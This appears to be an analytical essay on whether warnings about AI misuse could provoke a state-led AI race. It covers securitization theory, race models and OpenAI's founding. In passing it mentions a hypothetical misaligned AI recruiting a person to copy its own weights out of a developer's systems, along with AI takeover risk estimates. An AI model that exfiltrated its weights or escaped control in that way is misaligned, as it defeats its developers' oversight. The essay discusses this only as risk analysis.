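# The Fear That Warning About AI Misuse Fuels an AI Race

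## What the worry is, and why it depends on how hard alignment is

Some people who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence worry that warning about AI misuse could fuel an AI race. They suspect that a government told to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands may respond by building it faster itself, taking control of the leading companies and treating AI as a matter of national security. This worries alignment pessimists most, because they think that building advanced AI with anything like present methods will probably produce misaligned AI. If they are right, a race would bring on the catastrophe they fear most, and a well-meant warning about terrorists or dictators could do more damage than it prevents. Some of them may therefore say little about misuse, whatever they privately think of it.

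### Misuse, misalignment and racing

Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system that does what they ask. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend, and alignment is the work of preventing that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. It separates the two risks by adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. It defines misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, which leaves out a developer, or a government that owns the system, with bad intentions of its own. Discussing the fear of a race requires a wider definition that includes them, because governments often worry about misuse by a rival state with its own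 laboratories.

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog essay on ways AI could go badly, uses "catastrophic misuse" only for human use of AI that causes a catastrophe on a national or global scale. Such a catastrophe could still be far from human extinction, which matters when weighing it against losing control of AI altogether.

Misalignment and misuse can combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the developer's computers. Reducing one danger can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend the view that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably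 follows its user will also follow a user who wants to kill people. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. So the easier alignment turns out to be, the larger the share of the remaining danger that comes from people misusing AI.

Racing means developing AI faster and with less care because a rival might get there first. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a specific weapon. They speak instead of a technology race, which may contain an arms race in military applications. A 2023 essay in TIME argues that one side can in theory pull ahead and win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Nationalization means that the government owns or directly controls leading AI development,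 in full or in part. A crash programme is a hurried state-backed effort to build advanced AI before a rival does, and it may or may not involve nationalization.

### Securitization

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, the central figures of the Copenhagen School, gave political science the term securitization for the process by which a danger becomes a matter of security. In one of their definitions, quoted by Stritzel (2007), a political community comes to treat something as "an existential threat to a valued referent object" and accepts a call for urgent and exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists five elements of the process. Suppose a scientist tells a legislature that terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen. The scientist is the securitizing actor, who presents the issue as a threat, and the legislators are the audience.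 The referent object, the thing to protect, is the nation, and the existential threat is the pathogen in terrorist hands. The extraordinary measures are steps the legislature would normally refuse, perhaps a secret programme or the seizure of a laboratory.

A portrayal succeeds in this sense if it persuades, whether or not the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the standard account, in which the relevant audience must accept the claim before it can make emergency measures legitimate. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* rejects that requirement, along with the requirement that the threat be existential. Her looser version fits the fear about AI warnings better, because an official can act on a private briefing without the public being persuaded.

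The effect of a warning depends a lot on what is said to be under threat, which theorists call the referent object. When it is larger than a state, such as all of humanity, they speak of macrosecuritization. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, is an example. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organizations and the press, and found that the scientists mostly named humanity as the thing at risk, while defence and security bodies named the nation. They also tagged passages by theme. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization accounted for 10.67% of the tags and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%.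 The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. The 25 texts are a small, selected sample, and the counts measure how institutions talk about AI, not how they react to a particular warning. Still, they make it plausible that a message about humanity would take on a different meaning in a defence ministry. Sears, a scholar of macrosecuritization, similarly found that rivalry between great powers defeated earlier appeals on humanity's behalf.

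### From a warning to a race

The fear depends on four claims. First, people who hear a warning about bad actors mainly take away that AI is a source of power. Second, they conclude that their own side must have that power before others do. Third, this leads to more money, secrecy and state control. Fourth, less time remains for alignment as a result. If any of these claims is false, the warning does not have the feared effect.

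Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the first step of this worry in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that calling AI "dangerous" tends to imply that it is "powerful and important", and that people who grasp the power before the danger rush to build it. He said he had seen this happen in several significant instances but could not give examples. A warning can have this effect only if it tells its audience something new. A government that already regards AI as the key to military and economic strength learns little about its importance from another account of how terrorists might use it.

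*The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (simeon_c, 2023) gives the most explicit argument for moving from "AI is power" to "we must have it first". It is a forum post, and its pseudonymous author says he wrote it quickly and is more confident in the general claim than in the details. He imagines the head of an AGI laboratory who worries mostly about misuse and believes his own laboratory is the most ethical. He argues that such a person should race, because whoever controls AGI will have unprecedented power over everyone else, so a rival with bad intentions must not get it. Even without such a rival, weaker systems in many hands could let large numbers of people make bioweapons, and the responsible laboratory would want a powerful defensive AGI before that happens. Since developers struggle to stop users from bypassing a model's safeguards (jailbreaking), the laboratory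 should also release little and move fast in private.

The same reasoning applies to governments as well as laboratories, but only if they hold both beliefs. A government that feared misuse but distrusted its own agencies as much as its rivals would have no reason to hurry. A government might also race against a competitor it doesn't consider malicious, if it thinks that coming second means ruin.

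Which bad actor a warning names may matter as much as the warning itself. If officials think of terrorists, the obvious responses are safeguards. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that sees AI-assisted bioweapons as a national threat and therefore requires developers to limit their models' abilities in biology, or tightens the screening of DNA orders. The state acts for its own security, but other countries become safer too. Measures aimed at a rival can also have this effect. Washington might force companies to protect their model weights from China, which would help keep them from terrorists as well. If officials think instead of beating a rival to transformative AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect more investment, less caution and harder negotiations, with a pre-emptive strike on another country's data centres as the extreme case. simeon_c's defensive AGI is an exception,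 because there the fear of terrorists is itself a reason to hurry.

Talk of rivals also narrows the range of policies that seem open. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), equating AI leadership with national security turns choices that have several legitimate answers into a yes-or-no question of survival, and major AI companies adopted this language in their submissions to the American government's AI Action Plan. This framing could lead to secrecy and state control, but plenty of AI policy can be justified without an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the duty to report training runs and test results in Biden's order resembles existing requirements for drug makers and aviation firms. Measures against misuse can also concentrate power without a race. For this reason, the *Windows on Theory* essay opposes broad limits on access to advanced AI and favors narrow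 restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

simeon_c expects a race to push laboratories towards the easiest patch that works, such as a little extra training, and to cut short both research into what goes on inside a model and tests for deception. He thinks this hurts efforts to prevent accidents (his word for what misaligned systems do) more than efforts to prevent misuse, because developers can control misuse, but not accidents, by restricting access. Apart from speed, he thinks the two camps want nearly the same things, including audits, licences and control over computing power.

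A government project well ahead of its rivals, however, could in principle go more slowly than the private companies it replaced. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a scenario in which the US government secures one to three years of lead time and uses it for safety, compared with two to nine months for a leading company acting alone. The fear holds only if the project uses its lead to get further ahead.

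### Three reasons for saying little about misuse

Silence about misuse is weak evidence of this fear, because people also stay silent for other reasons. Some think misuse is unlikely to matter much. When asked, simeon_c said that accidents worried him more than misuse, and that solving accidents would also solve misuse until AGI, though misuse would become a major worry again once aligned AGI exists. This is a judgement about the risks themselves, and a person who holds it will state it openly when asked.

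Others have limited time to speak. A half-hour with a minister or one newspaper column has room for one danger, and an alignment pessimist will choose misalignment, which again doesn't require hiding anything. Critics of the pessimists apply the same reasoning in reverse. A 2023 essay in Noema warned that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

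The remaining possibility is that a person believes misuse is a serious danger, has time to say so, and keeps quiet for fear of what the audience will do. Only this person is practising strategic emphasis, which means choosing which beliefs to stress based on how listeners are expected to react. Every sentence the person says can be true and still mislead listeners about how the speaker ranks the risks. An outsider might be able to detect this only by comparing what the person tells officials with the probabilities they give colleagues who ask. One reader of *The Cruel Trade-Off* immediately saw that the conflict had implications for outreach and messaging, but the post gives no advice on what to say.

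### When a warning is worth giving

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on alignment. None of the numbers comes from a survey or a forecast. Suppose that a public warning would cut the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 4% to 2%, because companies and governments tighten their safeguards. Suppose that it would also raise the chance of a crash programme from 30% to 40%. Let *d* stand for the number of percentage points that a crash programme adds to the chance of a misalignment catastrophe. The warning then saves 2 points of misuse risk and costs a tenth of *d* in misalignment risk:

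gain = 4 − 2 = 2 points

cost = (0.40 − 0.30) × *d* = 0.1 × *d*

If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the warning is worth giving when 0.1 × *d* is less than 2, which means *d* is below 20 points.

*d* is largest when alignment is hard but solvable, so it does not rise steadily with pessimism. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment, and intentional misuse is among the main remaining dangers. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused scientific work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, safety is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI. Extra time makes a great difference only in the intermediate scenarios. If alignment is easy, even a rushed programme would probably achieve it. If it is impossible, a slow programme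 fails too, so someone who expects doom at almost any speed must assign a small *d* to the crash programme.

That changes once the pessimist sees some chance that governments will stop AI development altogether, as many pessimists hope they will. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher consider four possible futures and think the best strategy is the one they call "Off Switch and Halt". A pessimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 95% if anyone builds advanced AI carefully and 98% if a crash programme does. With no chance of a halt, *d* is 3. If the same person sees a 40% chance of a halt without a crash programme and a 10% chance with one, the overall chance of catastrophe is 57% (0.6 × 95%) without the programme and about 88% (0.9 × 98%) with it. That makes *d* 31, so silence is the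 better choice. With these figures, silence becomes better than speaking out once the race cuts the chance of a halt from 40% to about 21%.

| Invented view | Misalignment catastrophe without crash programme | With crash programme | *d* (points) | Cost of warning (points) | Better course, given a gain of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 1% | 3% | 2 | 0.2 | Warn |
| Alignment is hard but solvable with time | 10% | 40% | 30 | 3.0 | Stay silent |
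| Doom at almost any speed, no chance of a halt | 95% | 98% | 3 | 0.3 | Warn |
| Doom at almost any speed, but a race may prevent a halt | 57% | 88% | 31 | 3.1 | Stay silent |

Some real estimates of *d* are large. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% where developers make almost no dedicated effort. That 68-point gap spans the full range of political will he considers, so it is an upper limit on the risk a crash programme might add. In a reply under simeon_c's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect a single developer's haste to add far less risk. He argued that much of the risk comes from worlds where catastrophe is about as likely as not, and that in the half where it happens, somebody else would probably cause it anyway. A more optimistic developer might therefore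 conclude that racing adds 0.03% to the risk of doom for every 1% it adds to their share of the future. Christiano concluded that telling developers the race is suicidal will not persuade them. A national programme would add more risk than one company, mainly because rival states might speed up in response.

The 20-point threshold also depends on how the two catastrophes are weighed. A person who thinks extinction is five times as bad as a misuse catastrophe should divide the threshold by five, which gives 4 points and changes no row of the table. A person who cares only whether humanity escapes both catastrophes should compare proportions instead. The warning raises the chance of escaping misuse from 96% to 98%, an increase of about a fiftieth. If the two dangers are independent, the warning is then worth giving only when a crash programme removes less than about a fifth of the chance of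 escaping misalignment. For the pessimist with no hope of a halt, the crash programme cuts that chance from 5% to 2%, so by this measure staying silent is better after all. The difference is small, since the chance of escaping both dangers is about 3.9% without the warning and 3.7% with it.

The most fragile assumption in the example is that a warning raises the chance of a crash programme from 30% to 40%. If it raised the chance only to 32%, the simple sum would put the threshold at 100 points, and by that calculation silence would not be the better choice for anyone in the table.

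## 2013 to 2017: the quarrel over who should build advanced AI

The fear that warnings feed a race rests partly on the claim that a developer who dreads what a competitor would do with AI will take risks to build it first. Three researchers expressed that claim as a mathematical model in 2013. Two years later, a group of Silicon Valley founders, worried that a single company might end up controlling advanced AI, started a competing laboratory called OpenAI. People who worry about uncontrolled AI have argued ever since about whether the founders made the world safer or started the race.

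### A model of a race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

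Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the more capable team the leader and the other the follower, and let *D* be the gap between their capabilities. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must make up the whole of *D* by giving up precautions, so its own safety has to fall just below *s* − *D*. If it does this and wins, its expected value is about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. The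 follower therefore overtakes only if

*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can raise its safety as far as *D*/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to stop short of that, because weaker precautions only make its own AI more likely to fail. It can't go any further either, because the follower holds its own precautions just low enough to win if the leader adds more. The leader's safety in equilibrium is therefore *D*/*e*, or 1 where *D*/*e* comes to more than 1, and Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The risk of disaster is whatever safety the leader has given up, 1 − *D*/*e*.

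If *D* is 0.2, the follower can catch up only by running a risk of disaster 20 percentage points higher than the leader's.

| Enmity (*e*) | Value of a rival's success (1 − *e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 0.8 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

Talk of bad actors raises the enmity between teams, *e*, which depends on what each team thinks a rival would do with a working AI. Two teams that expect each other to use AI reasonably well have a low *e*, and the leader can take full precautions. If a warning, even a true one, persuades them that each is competing with a would-be dictator, *e* approaches 1 and the risk rises to 80%, although neither team's skill has changed.

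The risk also rises fastest at the lower levels of enmity. Going from 0.2 to 0.25 adds 20 points of risk, as much as going from 0.5 to 1. If real developers behaved at all like this, a warning would do much more harm among competitors who still mostly trusted each other than among those who already expected the worst.

The risk depends on what teams know as well as on enmity. The paper has formulas for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, when capability can vary by as much as safety can, the average risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, about 56% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows nothing must assume it has an even chance of winning without cutting precautions, and at this level of enmity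 cutting them isn't worth the added danger. Armstrong and colleagues call the danger from added knowledge an information hazard. They also find that extra teams usually raise the risk, though not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot.

Their advice is to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

The model leaves out a great deal, above all any option to stop. Every team competes, and one of them always builds the AI. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can expect a value of only 0.2 and the follower nothing. If both valued a world without advanced AI at 0.5, they would prefer that nobody built it, but the model gives them no way to choose that. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to leave the equilibrium when the situation is especially dangerous, but they don't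 work out how such an agreement would hold. For an alignment pessimist who hopes for a halt, losing the option to stop is most of the damage a race could do.

They also assume that a team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI completely safe, which pessimists doubt. The model does not include a government. In *AI arms race*, a 2017 discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked Armstrong about adding a regulator. Another comment raised the possibility that an AI needs some kinds of safety to work at all, in which case cutting precautions would not always make a team faster.

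Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that every team has the same level of enmity and knows how much risk the others are taking, and they note that a fuller model could relax both assumptions. The second matters a lot in practice, because a team that thinks its rival is careless may want to win even if it has no quarrel with the rival's intentions. The belief that a rival was careless was part of the reason OpenAI was founded.

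### The founding of OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose aim was AGI, in 2014. DeepMind's founders also worried about safety, and two of them, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, had met at a lecture on the subject. By 2015 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, was publicly calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, discussed starting their own laboratory. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, told the magazine Persuasion that these early talks were all about being more responsible than DeepMind, and called them "a competitive safety thing". Altman raised the idea at a dinner in Menlo Park with several people who worked on AI safety, including Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah.

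Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity and distribute it as widely and evenly as possible. Their public argument was mainly about who should own AI. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy at the launch, Altman said that OpenAI's work would be usable by everyone instead of by "just Google". Musk said that he wanted many AIs rather than a few, tied as far as possible to the will of individual people. *Should AI Be Open?* (Scott Alexander, 2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the exchange at length.

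Levy asked whether this wouldn't also empower a "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the few who aren't, and that many AIs would similarly stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which might go wrong on its own or fall into Dr. Evil's hands. Musk said more bluntly that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to put it into as many hands as possible.

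The founders feared misuse and one owner having too much power, so they started another developer. simeon_c's imagined laboratory head reasons similarly, racing to keep AGI from going to someone worse. He would keep his models private, though, while Musk and Altman promised to give theirs away.

OpenAI is still an imperfect example of a misuse warning causing a race. Musk's best-known warnings were about AI's destructive power in general, and Mallaby suggests the founders thought DeepMind might be careless as well as too powerful. No government took part, nobody called for emergency powers, and the money was private. But the case does show people who took the dangers seriously deciding to build the technology themselves, partly because of who else might build it.

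### Bad owners or uncontrolled AI

Alexander thought the founders were worried about the wrong danger. He pointed out that everyone in the interview talked about who would "use" an AI far more powerful than humanity, as if controlling it would be easy. He wrote that if Dr. Evil turned out to have the first superintelligence under control, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because that is more control than anyone has a right to expect.

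He proposed a different pair of characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and is willing to test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win an even race because testing takes time. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him a large enough lead to test carefully. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

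Alexander thought the danger of sharing AI research depends on takeoff, the speed at which AI goes from modest to superhuman abilities, and on whether people can control such a system. He agreed that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, since there will be many systems of roughly equal power and the main question is who owns them. If takeoff is fast and control is hard, spreading the research is disastrous. If takeoff is fast but the AI still does as it is told, Dr. Evil becomes a real threat, which Alexander thought was also a reason not to hand him the research.

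The weakest part of Alexander's argument concerns bad owners. He expected governments to deal with a company that became too powerful, as the American government had threatened to break up Microsoft. He thought a company secretly taking over the world would be a much smaller disaster than extinction, and wrote that he would probably prefer Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to some existing rulers. But a government that broke up such a company could keep the technology for itself, and Alexander did not discuss a state using AI against its own citizens. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction has little reason to accept his comparison.

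Alexander discussed misuse at length and said openly that he ranked it below losing control of AI, whereas people suspect alignment pessimists of keeping quiet about misuse. His reasons concerned the size of the two dangers and didn't include how officials might react.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, reported disagreement over openness both inside and outside the AI safety community, and thought that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander. He wanted overwhelming public opinion in favour of openness and against secret, large-scale AI projects. He also argued that if the first human-level AI needs enormous computing power, published research would help a careless amateur much less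 than Alexander feared, though it would still help a careless government.

OpenAI's founders conceded part of Alexander's point in private. In an email to the other founders early in 2016, research director Ilya Sutskever accepted that if takeoff were fast and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build a dangerous system. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. To him, "open" meant that everyone should share the benefits, and it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. The public, which had heard that the laboratory's work would be available to everybody, did not see the email until OpenAI published it in 2024.

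Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He found the short-term effects of openness mostly good and the long-term effects complicated by competition. If several developers are closely matched, it is harder for any of them to monopolize AI, an outcome OpenAI wanted to prevent, but also harder for any of them to slow down for safety.

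The 2013 model, which Bostrom had helped to write, can be used to put figures on this trade-off, although he didn't do so. Openness may lower enmity, because a rival's victory is less frightening when everybody will have the technology. But it also shrinks the leader's advantage, and the risk rises as the ratio of lead to enmity, *D*/*e*, falls. As before, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 give a risk of 80%. If publishing halves both, the risk stays at 80%. If it halves enmity but cuts the lead to 0.05, the risk rises to 90%. In this model, OpenAI's plan would reduce the danger only if it lowered enmity by a larger proportion than it shrank the lead. New entrants who learn from the published work would make that harder.

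### Yudkowsky's charge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged OpenAI's launch much more harshly, writing on Twitter in 2021 that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said that Musk had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" by making it about which monkey would get the "poison banana". He thinks advanced AI will kill whoever builds it unless someone solves alignment first, so a fight over who owns it can only bring that outcome sooner.

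Readers argued over the posts in a LessWrong thread, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One participant made the charge more specific, arguing that because of OpenAI there were two leading AGI laboratories to coordinate instead of one, and that more people had come to expect laboratories to publish their work, which would put pressure on a laboratory that later wanted to be cautious. The participant added that OpenAI had drawn in new companies by publishing the techniques behind its GPT language models and the finding that such models improve predictably with scale. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay by another critic, argued similarly that however dangerous DeepMind might have been by itself, a credible close competitor made it more dangerous, and that OpenAI's published results could help others who cared less about safety than either laboratory.

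How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on what would have happened without it. Before it was founded, Google, a very rich company, already owned DeepMind and had a claim to any AGI it built. Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were doing AI research too. In the LessWrong thread, one person doubted that cooperation had good prospects anyway, and another thought the race had long been out of control, with competitors nobody could list. A third asked what cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have destroyed, and nobody named an agreement or joint project that ended because of the launch. Even the participant who had made the case against OpenAI admitted that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway. He thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

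This leaves a narrower charge, that OpenAI made the competition start sooner and more openly. The charge is plausible, since OpenAI did publish influential work, but nobody can measure how many months or years sooner the competition came. Some also argue that openness makes a race less intense, and another participant compared it with the inspections that made nuclear arms treaties possible. A laboratory that knows its rivals will publish, and that it can catch up within weeks, can spend time on alignment, but one that can't see its rivals has to assume the worst. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result, because in their model the leader cuts precautions when it can see a rival close behind. The two arguments differ mainly over whether falling a few weeks behind means losing, as it does in the model, where only the first AI counts.

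Yudkowsky did not think that secrecy would solve the problem either. In a 2023 question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*), he called the plan to make everything open source "the original suicidal vision" and OpenAI's later commercial turn an insufficient improvement. He said that if he ran the company he would rename it "ClosedAI", because staying closed under the old name made secrecy look like a sleazy way to make money rather than a way to keep humanity alive. When a host suggested that the answer was to keep the knowledge private, he replied that keeping everything closed and in the right hands "will also kill you".

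On that view, an alignment pessimist gains little by warning about bad owners, since good owners would fail too. This reason for saying little about misuse is separate from the fear of provoking a race. Yudkowsky did sometimes choose his words for their effect, however. In the same session, the hosts asked whether OpenAI had the most advanced AI project he knew of. He said no, but refused to name the competitor because people might then want to work there.

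Some participants in the LessWrong thread also showed this kind of caution. One had once been reluctant to discuss OpenAI in public, and described having acted as though a "benevolent conspiracy" were working out which conversations would push AI politics in a useful direction. That person now thought it better to reason in public. Another commenter wanted no public discussion at all, for fear of a culture war, while someone who had worked at OpenAI for over five years wanted the conversation to happen. They were all deciding whether to talk about a company's effect on the race, and misuse hardly came up. Still, some people in this community considered the political consequences before speaking.

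### The founders fall out

OpenAI's founders had set out to keep AI out of any single party's control, but within two years they were divided over who should control it. OpenAI (2024) published its timeline of the dispute during its legal fight with Musk. According to the timeline, the laboratory realized early in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and that summer Musk and the others agreed that a for-profit company was the next step. In the autumn, by OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and the others refused because they did not want to give him unilateral control of OpenAI and its technology.

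This is one party's version. Musk sued Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accusing them of betraying a shared plan for a nonprofit that would guide AI for the good of humanity. They answered that he was trying to help his own AI company. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). She had made clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI, according to the paper's follow-up, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not decide which side had kept to the 2015 plan. Musk said he would appeal.

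## 2018 to 2023: choosing which warnings to spread

Governments began to treat AI as a contest between nations while OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should control their laboratory. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that American technology and defence circles noticed immediately. A sponsored article by a defence contractor and a think tank soon described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. American officials who were warned about AI after that had already heard that they were in a race.

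### The harm in talking about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the rhetoric of an AI race from an actual race and argued that both are dangerous. An actual race could reward developers for cutting corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They also thought it would be dangerous for anyone to win, because the winner might hold an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

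Talk of an AI race can do damage even if nobody is racing yet. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines that draws on their paper, warns that people who believe in a race may drop ethical and safety considerations from research because they see them as "impediments". It adds that constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe makes the fear of inferiority a main motive for AI research. An official who thinks a rival is racing may relax the rules at home, and the rival may take this as proof that a race has begun.

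Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019). He saw many separate competitions in AI, with different and changing leaders, and called AGI speculative. But he thought AGI might at some point seem imminent, and that a different kind of race could then start, perhaps without room for many winners. He wrote on one slide that "Beliefs matter", and he put rhetoric first on his list of things to work on immediately.

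Telling a minister that AI may soon escape human control makes AGI seem imminent, just as warning about misuse does. So does a company's advertising of its progress. If the belief that AGI is close starts the race, alignment pessimists can't avoid fueling it just by leaving terrorists and dictators out of their warnings.

These were arguments about what could happen, and nobody had measured the effect. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study by a Georgetown University think tank, used the language of public debate to gauge opinion among leaders and the public, and warned that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety. This method can show that opinion has become more competitive, but not which warning, if any, made it so. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who objected to talk of races rather than talk of misuse, wanted the research community to help find other ways of describing AI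 that would encourage collaboration.

### Karnofsky's caution and competition frames

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky turned the question into advice for people who wanted to help. Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* described two ways of thinking about AI that could automate science and technology. The caution frame focuses on how the world builds such AI, and the competition frame on who builds it first.

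| | Caution frame | Competition frame |
|---|---|---|
| What matters most | Avoiding haste that leaves everyone worse off | Which countries, companies or people lead |
| Foreign policy | Build trust between major powers and push back against hawkish moves | Often adversarial |
| Money for AI | Discourage governments and investors from pouring it in | Invest more in, for example, less authoritarian countries |
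| AI laboratories | Think through the consequences before publishing or scaling up | Speed up the laboratories whose leaders seem wise |
| Usual view of alignment | Very hard, and harder in a race | Easy, or a confused worry |

He ranked four ways the transition to such AI could go, from worst to best. The first was misaligned AI that pushes humanity aside. The second was what he called adversarial technological maturity, in which rival countries or coalitions with extremely advanced technology try to outpace or fight each other. The third was a world where countries negotiate limits in advance, and the fourth was one coordinated enough to put off irreversible steps while people decide together what they want. He allowed exceptions to this order, since a contest that handed power to people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

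Misuse by a government appears in the second-worst outcome. Karnofsky feared that a totalitarian regime might use the technology to entrench itself permanently, and that countries which suspected each other of planning this might attack or race each other to prevent it. So in his account the fear of a rival's misuse helps cause the disaster, even if the fear is reasonable. The ranking does not include terrorists, whom he discussed in a later Cold Takes overview, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. There he mentioned Nick Bostrom's scenario in which home biology tools would let anybody with basic training kill millions.

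Karnofsky expected people to overrate the competition frame. Helping the good side beat the bad side is more exciting than preventing an impersonal accident that hurts everybody, and people tend to be too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company or country can also be lucrative. The danger of falling behind a frightening rival is also easier to understand than misaligned AI, which is abstract and reminds people of *The Terminator*. These are plausible guesses about psychology, which Karnofsky presented as his own expectations.

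He gave serious weight to both frames, including competition, and said he was quite uncertain which mattered more. He also pointed out that a person worried about haste might still want one country to hurry now so that it could slow down later. Much depended on how hard alignment is. In an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of how likely alignment failures are to ruin much of the future's value ranged from under 5% to over 95%.

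Karnofsky was particularly nervous about people telling American policymakers how important AI was so that the United States would develop it first. He expected these policymakers to think about competition and neglect caution, and worried about a nationalized project focused only on staying ahead. Such a project might also prompt other countries to start their own. Some of them could raise huge sums of government money faster than the United States, so America might have a better chance of leading if most research stayed in private companies. If he was right, a warning that led to nationalization could backfire even on someone who only wanted an American lead.

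### How a warning backfires

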